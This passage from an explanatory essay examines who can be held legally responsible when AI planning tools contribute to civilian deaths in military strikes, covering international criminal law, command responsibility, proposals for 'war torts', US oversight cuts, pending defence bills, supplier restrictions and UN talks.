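The third commander in the table is reckless, meaning aware of a serious risk and willing to take it. The Protocol's own list of grave breaches, which states must prosecute, covers attacks carried out "wilfully". In the Galić case, the trial judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this word includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence. But they were considering attacks on civilians, and the Protocol's grave breach for excessive incidental harm also requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive. Recklessness is therefore most likely to be enough for a conviction when the machine has misidentified the target. An officer who knows that a program is often wrong, but approves a strike on a man it has marked as a fighter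 without trying to check, is more likely to be convicted than the commander in the workshop case.

Criminal lawyers have seldom had to decide whether knowing an error rate can make a commander guilty. If one in ten people marked as targets is a civilian, an officer who approves a single strike knows only of a 10% risk, but a general who approves 100 such strikes can be more than 99.9% sure that at least one will kill a civilian by mistake. Statistical knowledge alone can't be enough for guilt, because the crimes in the Statute concern particular attacks and every commander in a long war can be nearly certain that some mistake will occur. It would count for more against a general who knew the error rate, could have halved it with little effort and chose not to.

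Delegating the weighing to a machine may also remove evidence of guilt. The Statute's Elements of Crimes require the accused to have personally judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who never weighed the harm, because the screen showed "not excessive", may have breached a legal duty but, for the same reason, not committed the crime. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as some national courts do, but it is not clear that the ICC would.

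The ICC also lacks jurisdiction over many of the relevant strikes. Israel, Iran and the United States have not joined it. It claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine is a member, but it would normally have no jurisdiction over an attack by US forces in Iran.

National military law can punish carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty, but the penalties have been light. In 2015 the crew of a US aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine others.

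### Superiors and investigations

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of a crime that subordinates committed. The Rome Statute applies it to a military commander who knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, and who failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes.

Command responsibility covers a general's careless reliance on a machine only if a subordinate committed a crime, even though its "should have known" standard is easier for a prosecutor to meet than actual knowledge. If the officer who approved the workshop strike honestly believed the block was empty, there was no crime for a general to prevent. The planner's role doesn't change this, because software can't commit a crime. The general who bought an untested planner and set a pace that ruled out checking may have done more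 than the officer to cause the deaths and still not be liable under the doctrine.

Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck's customary-law study also includes a rule that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces and, where appropriate, prosecute the suspects. Even if this duty is read narrowly to exclude accidents, a credible report of civilian deaths should lead to at least a preliminary inquiry, because nobody can tell whether the workshop strike was an accident until someone has found out what the commander saw and when. When a machine is involved, investigators also need the logs and the version of the software used, which the force has to preserve before the next update.

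An investigation does little for public accountability if nobody publishes it. On July 13, 2026, 25 US senators wrote to Hegseth and the head of Central Command to ask for the complete Minab report, a version fit for public release, and a plan to prevent another such strike. They set a deadline of July 20 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published the findings by late November.

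### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argues that the programmer can't foresee everything a learning system will do and may have warned the buyer about that. The officer who sent the weapon can't control which target it chooses, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

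This argument may still apply to a machine planner even though a person approves each strike, because that approval may hide the problem. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a human operator who had little control over it, much as part of a car crumples to protect the rest. An analyst who has 20 seconds per target is in that position, and blaming the analyst would not hold the person who set that limit responsible.

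The usual reply is that human choices led to every part of the failure. In the workshop case, a developer may have known that evacuation claims were true only 75% of the time outside the original test area. A procurement official may have skipped a local test, and a senior officer may have set the number of targets per day. The commander left a report unopened. None of them had to predict the exact sentence the planner would write to be responsible, just as a hospital manager who schedules surgeons for 30-hour shifts doesn't have to predict which patient will die.

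This reply seems right about moral responsibility, but it is less reassuring about the law, because each of these people may have been only negligent, and negligence is generally not an international crime. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) similarly argues that state, command and individual criminal responsibility all still apply when a force uses AI, but become harder to enforce when flawed data, wrong outputs and poor oversight combine.

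The gap is also older than AI. After the bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, and no court tried anyone. Software adds more contributors, some in private companies, and each can say another was responsible. Palantir's position on Minab was that it was not responsible for the underlying intelligence, while the people choosing targets could say they had relied on a platform the Pentagon gave them.

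### Paying without proving a crime

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed compensation to address part of this gap. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, Crootof argued for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must pay, even if no one committed a crime. States would be liable for serious violations of IHL that their autonomous weapons caused, without proof that any person intended them. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

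Under the broader version, the families in the apartment block would need to show that the state's strike killed their relatives and that the dead were civilians. They wouldn't need to show what the commander believed or why the planner was wrong, which are both usually secret. The state would have to pay even in the variant where the staff did everything feasible.

A duty to pay for casualties could also change how a force uses its planners. Suppose 200 night strikes rely on claims that a block has been evacuated, a quarter of those claims are false, and 600 casualties are expected. At an invented $50,000 per casualty, the state would owe $30 million. Sending someone to check every block beforehand, at $20,000 a visit, would cost $4 million. At present the force pays for the visits but not for the harm that errors do to residents.

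One serious objection is that a rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, so they can't replace prosecution of deliberate crimes. Fighters' relatives may also claim that the dead were civilians, and in a ruined city it can be hard to establish whose bomb fell. The larger obstacle is that states would have to agree to a system that would often make them pay their enemies' citizens. Existing payments are voluntary and much smaller. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. It paid about $6,000 for each person killed at Kunduz. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to civilians, enough for 60 casualties at $50,000 each.

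Better public reporting would need less agreement between states. Human Rights Watch wants states to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians, and to create accessible ways for victims to seek a remedy. Without disclosure, victims' families may never learn that a machine planner was involved, though disclosure wouldn't compensate them.

### The US civilian-harm programme

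The United States had begun to build many of the institutions and procedures that accountability requires. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan on civilian harm. It called for specialists at the military commands, common procedures for assessing and investigating reports of casualties, and a centre of excellence to support them. The plan gave particular people the job of finding out what had gone wrong, though it did not make anyone criminally liable.

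The Trump administration has since dismantled most of this in practice, and the centre is down to a handful of staff. The administration has sought to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law first, according to an unnamed Pentagon official in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Just Security describes the programme's legal and policy frameworks as intact on paper but its resources as drastically diminished.

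Turse reports that the Pentagon has built an AI assistant for the remaining staff. If the assistant checks a strike against the same database that mislabelled the target, it may wrongly find that the strike hit no civilian site. It could save time by sorting witness reports or finding photographs, but it would be a poor substitute for an investigator who can question the label.

Oversight of the AI itself is thinly staffed too. In 2022, the Pentagon assigned an office to oversee responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten positions, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

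### What Congress may require

Hegseth has told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. CNN points out that US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Members of Congress tried to add such limits in 2026, in separate bills and in the annual defence act, which sets Pentagon policy.

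The two chambers took different approaches in their versions of the act.

| | Senate version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting | AI that supports or materially influences decisions on force, including planning and target development |
| Human responsibility | Commanders must be able to supervise, intervene, stop the use of force and ensure that it is lawful | The Pentagon must address the subject in a revised directive |
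| Records | Target selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Progress | Committee approval on June 10; a vote to move towards debate failed on July 14 | The House passed it on July 22 |

The Senate's version is more specific, and Liang describes the House's as more deferential to the Pentagon. But the House wording covers machine planners more plainly. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said it would be a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that such tools need oversight but worried that the restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the tools improve.

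Neither version had become law by early December. The House vote was 216 to 212, and the Senate motion fell short at 50 to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The leaders of both chambers have been preparing a compromise, which Faisal (2026) reported on December 4 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* was expected within days. It was not yet clear whether the targeting provisions would survive. The 2026 defence act, which became law, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

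Some of the separate bills deal more directly with who would answer. According to Just Security, Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make the military name a commander who answers for each attack, or each type of attack, under military and international law. In the workshop case, this would at least settle whose decision it was, though the bill is about autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and might not cover a strike with an ordinary bomb. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in June. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that it would require documentation and audits for "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting.

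According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military deploys an AI system, and none provides for an investigation when such a system has contributed to civilian deaths. Most of the reporting rules are about technical failures. A repository that logged only malfunctions could leave out a strike like the one at Minab, where the software may have worked as designed on a false record. Requiring a report on every strike in which AI played a part and civilians died would cover such a case without anyone first having to prove that the software was at fault.

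### Limits set by suppliers

A company can restrict how customers use its model, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over such restrictions. On January 9 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI.

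There are reasonable arguments for and against letting a developer restrict how a military uses its planner. A private company is not accountable to voters, and a military can't easily plan operations around restrictions that a supplier may reinterpret. But the developer often knows best where its model fails. Allowing "any lawful use" also leaves the customer to decide whether a use is lawful, and a planner too unreliable for a task can make it hard for the customer to comply with the law.

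Neither of the disputed safeguards would have prevented the workshop strike. A planner that recommends a target to a commander is not a fully autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude within Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose munitions. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief declared under oath that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. With several models available, one company's refusal may change little beyond which model a force uses.

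Duties that apply to every supplier would avoid that problem. Under the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should already avoid contributing to abuses, and Human Rights Watch argues that they should take more care when they sell to parties in a conflict. In October 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Reporting known error rates and the conditions in which they rise would help accountability most. A commander who had received that information could no longer claim ignorance of the risk, and a company that withheld it would find it much harder to blame the user.

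### Negotiations at the United Nations

Diplomats discuss machine planners and autonomous weapons in separate UN processes. General Assembly Resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, addressed military AI in general and led to informal exchanges among states and other participants in Geneva in June 2026. These exchanges could cover decision support, but they were not treaty negotiations.

Human Rights Watch limited its submission to AI that supports decisions on force and left autonomous weapons to its other work. It called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states had ensured, among other things, that people keep meaningful control and that systems don't work faster than their users can think. It also criticised the political declarations that states have adopted since 2023, arguing that their abstract language of "responsibility"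 can obscure obligations the law already imposes.

"The basis for targeting decisions" would need a careful definition. It clearly covers a program that nominates people for attack. It probably shouldn't cover an alert that a family has just entered a building, since switching that off could get people killed. A moratorium limited to nominations, rankings and judgments about whether harm is excessive would address most of the risks and keep the more promising protective uses.

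The separate process on autonomous weapons has gone further. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

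Decision support appears to fall outside those rules. The experts' draft text from 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. A planner that produces a list for a commander doesn't engage anything. If states keep that definition, the new rules would cover a weapon that chose and attacked the workshop by itself, but not a commander who approved the same attack after reading a planner's summary for a few seconds.
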